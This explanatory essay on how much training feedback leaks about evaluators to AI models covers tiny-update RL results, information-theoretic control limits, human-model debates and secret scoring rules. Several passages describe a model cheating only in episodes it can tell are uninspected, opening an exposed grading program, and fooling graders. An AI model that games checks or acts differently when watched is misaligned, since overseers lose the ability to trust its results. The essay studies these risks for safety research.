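U, Σ and V describe the few directions in which W acts most strongly, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v, which many layers can share. The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions.

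| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues offer an explanation based on information. A model that imitates a worked solution has to store every detail of its wording, because nothing in the solution shows which details matter. A reward carries at most one bit, but that bit concerns only whether the answer was right.

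The run made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the update could hold only 208. This cap also covers more than the limit of one bit per episode does, because it applies to everything the update could have absorbed during the run, including the content of prompts and any files the model opened.

However, identifying the favourite among 1,000 features takes only about ten bits, so 208 bits is enough to do it 20 times over. The developer would have to set the cap below ten bits to restrict guesses about that feature, but even a single number takes 16 bits in this format, and training just one raised the score by about four points. That number moves every layer along the same random direction, so it is unlikely to encode which feature raters favour, but a 16-bit cap does not rule this out.

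Choices made outside the update can also give the model information about its evaluators. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each size and kept the best, which could contribute another 2.8 bits. More importantly, their starting model had already been through instruction training, so its billions of weights may contain far more information about earlier evaluators than a 26-byte update could add.

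They suspect that the model already knew the necessary maths and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. In a second set of experiments, they took the untrained model's score on the same word problems from another group's evaluation. That score was 88.2 per cent, and training just 13 numbers raised it to 91.8. Part of the original 15-point gain may therefore reflect the format of the answers. The improvement was larger on harder tests. Across six maths tests, the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent when training changed 13 numbers, and to 55.2 per cent when it changed all the weights.

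The tests were all in maths, so this may not carry over to tact, honesty or judgment. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. Larger models needed fewer than smaller ones, so a tight cap may reduce performance less as models grow. But a larger model has probably also learned more about graders from its pretraining text, and the cap does not limit that knowledge.

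Of the works discussed here, the study by Morris and colleagues comes closest to testing a leakage bound on a language model. They trained models with updates small enough to imply such a bound, but they measured accuracy in maths and not what the updates revealed about the grader. An experimenter could build on their method by giving the grader a secret preference for one of 1,000 features, training models with updates of different sizes, and checking how often an outsider or the model could name the feature.

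### What a few leaked bits can do

Suppose a developer did hold the leak to a few bits. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a theorem that makes this sound safe. They consider a controller that tries to make a system's state more predictable, and they show that

reduction in entropy ≤ best reduction possible without looking + I(X; C)

where I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller C. For example, a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch cannot make its final position any more predictable. One that can see it can always leave it off, so one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty.

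But a predictable outcome isn't necessarily the one the controller wants. *Goal-directed optimisation requires information* (2026) gives the example of a person who has to go out suitably dressed for rain or sunshine. Staying at home every day fails predictably in any weather and takes no information, so the theorem can't show that someone who always goes out suitably dressed has information about the weather. The essay proves a related limit for reaching a chosen goal, with an extra correction term, and that limit does show this.

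A theorem in *Do-Divergence* limits how much an agent's results can change when it acts on what it observes instead of taking the same mix of actions blindly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of results is at most the mutual information between actions and observations. Suppose a model gets a bad answer past its evaluators 1 per cent of the time when it picks its tricks blindly. If its choices instead carry one bit of information about the evaluators, the theorem allows its success rate to rise as high as 28 per cent.

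A few bits can have a still greater effect when they unlock a wider choice of outcomes. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* recounts how the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock. Wentworth measured optimisation by how much choice an agent has over the outcome, and found that one bit of observation can unlock far more than one bit of optimisation. For example, a channel might transmit a million-bit message only if the sender also gives the right 50-bit password. Someone who has to guess the password can send about a billionth of a bit on average, while someone who knows it can send a million bits.

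Evaluators' checks can work like that channel. Suppose a developer inspects one episode in 100, and one of 1,000 possible features of the prompt, such as an unusual date, marks the inspected episodes. If a model cheats in every episode, its chance of getting through 1,000 episodes without an inspection is about one in 23,000. If it knows the feature, it can cheat in about 990 of them and never be caught. Ten bits from feedback would be enough to identify the feature, and the model could then tell from each prompt whether the episode would be inspected.

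### What the model already knows

A cap on leakage limits only how much feedback can multiply a model's chance of guessing right. The starting chance depends on what the model already knew. If pretraining text has already narrowed the 1,000 candidate features to ten equally likely ones, three bits of leakage allow the model to name the right one up to 80 per cent of the time. Without that narrowing, the limit would be 0.8 per cent.

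Even a cap of a few bits on feedback might have allowed the training that made one model act on what it had read about 52 invented biases. No cap on training feedback would stop a model from opening a grading program left accessible during its next task.

### The case for models that know little about people

Some researchers would go further and keep AI systems from modelling people at all. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, argues for more research into systems without human models. They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns about people's preferences or thinking from what people say, do or approve of.

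The first argument is that human modelling makes human judgment a less independent check on an AI system, because it raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and that judgment. For example, a system might design a transit network for a new city, which its developers test on invented city data. If the designs look good and the system knows about transport but not about what people find convincing, this is fair evidence that the designs are good. If the system also has an accurate model of human approval, it may have found designs that merely look good, which may be easier to produce.

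Kumar and Garrabrant accept that leaving out human models does not fully solve the problem of designs that fool their evaluators. Developers who reject bad-looking designs and repair the system will still favour systems whose designs fool them, over many versions. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts once per version rather than throughout the system's own search for a design.

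Their second argument concerns programming errors that make a system pursue the opposite of its goal. A system meant to solve puzzles would probably just leave them unsolved, but one whose goal accurately described what people want could produce whatever they want least. A system that predicts people well is also close to one that manipulates them, since both tasks need much the same knowledge.

The essay acknowledges that it's unclear how a system that knows nothing about people could be very useful, and that instructions meant to spell out a task completely tend to omit things people care about. It also notes that even a set of puzzles contains some information about whoever made them.

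Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on learning people's biases from their behaviour, replied that avoiding human models would sacrifice too much performance. Each bit of information about what people want halves the range of things a system might do, and the most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits. A system with that much information about what people want has a human model, even if nobody built one in. Developers could therefore avoid human models only by giving up the most useful systems, which Shah thought unlikely without very strong global coordination or a single developer far ahead of the rest.

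Shah agreed that human models make manipulation easier, but thought the loss of independent checks mattered much less than designing the system well. Human oversight could be one of the main ways to do that, and a system that people oversee closely will probably learn about them.

In a later exchange, Garrabrant gave a different main reason, which was that safe and dangerous reasoning about people are hard to tell apart. If a system is supposed to think only about transistors, an overseer might notice if it started thinking about people. Shah favoured pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which would provide some of this benefit.

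Developers of large language models have mostly made this choice already by training on human text. Kumar and Garrabrant remarked that an AI trained this way is much more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in a computer-generated world. A developer can still try to withhold narrower facts, such as the questions in a hidden test, the timing of inspections and the faults that current graders miss. The argument about independent checks applies to these facts too, and withholding them reduces usefulness much less than withholding everything about people. The exception is a system meant to correct for its evaluators' blind spots, as in Lang and Forré's proposal.

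### When secret scoring rules backfire

Hiding a scoring rule from the people being scored can also hurt whoever does the scoring. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), by Ghalme and colleagues, studies this for decisions such as loans, where applicants can improve their scores without becoming better borrowers. It calls the extra error from secrecy the "price of opacity". According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), Ghalme and colleagues were the first to show that this price can be positive, so that a decision-maker sometimes makes fewer errors by publishing the rule.

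Keeping a standard secret can make decisions less accurate. Suppose a lender wants to approve everybody whose true score is at least 50. Applicants can raise their measured score by up to ten points by tidying up their paperwork, so the lender sets the bar at 60. If the bar is public, everybody from 50 upwards reaches it and nobody below 50 can, so the lender makes no errors. If the bar is secret and applicants believe it is 55, those who start between 50 and 55 raise their score only to 55, and those between 55 and 60 do nothing because they think they already pass. The lender then rejects both groups, even though it wanted to approve them.

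A model with a wrong belief about its grader could fail in a similar way. If it incorrectly predicts that the grader wants the shortest program, it may leave out tests that the developer would have welcomed, and the developer may attribute the missing tests to a lack of ability.

Keeping a pay scheme secret can also help. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse a worker with two tasks who alone knows which is easier. If the pay scheme is public, the worker concentrates on the easier task. A risk-averse worker who doesn't know which task will earn more spreads effort over both. The uncertainty burdens the worker, but Ederer and colleagues identify conditions in which secret schemes are better overall and eliminate the entire loss caused by the worker's private knowledge.

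Their result depends on risk aversion, which a trained model may not have. Suppose a coin toss decides whether tests or documentation will count towards the reward, and tests take less effort. A cautious worker does some of each to avoid earning nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and an hour on either task earns the same on average. A model trained this way therefore has no reason to spread its effort unless extra work on one task brings diminishing rewards.

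The lender kept its standard secret, and good borrowers failed because they did not know what to aim for. A developer can avoid that problem by telling the model exactly what counts as a secure program and hiding only which of its programs a specialist will attack.
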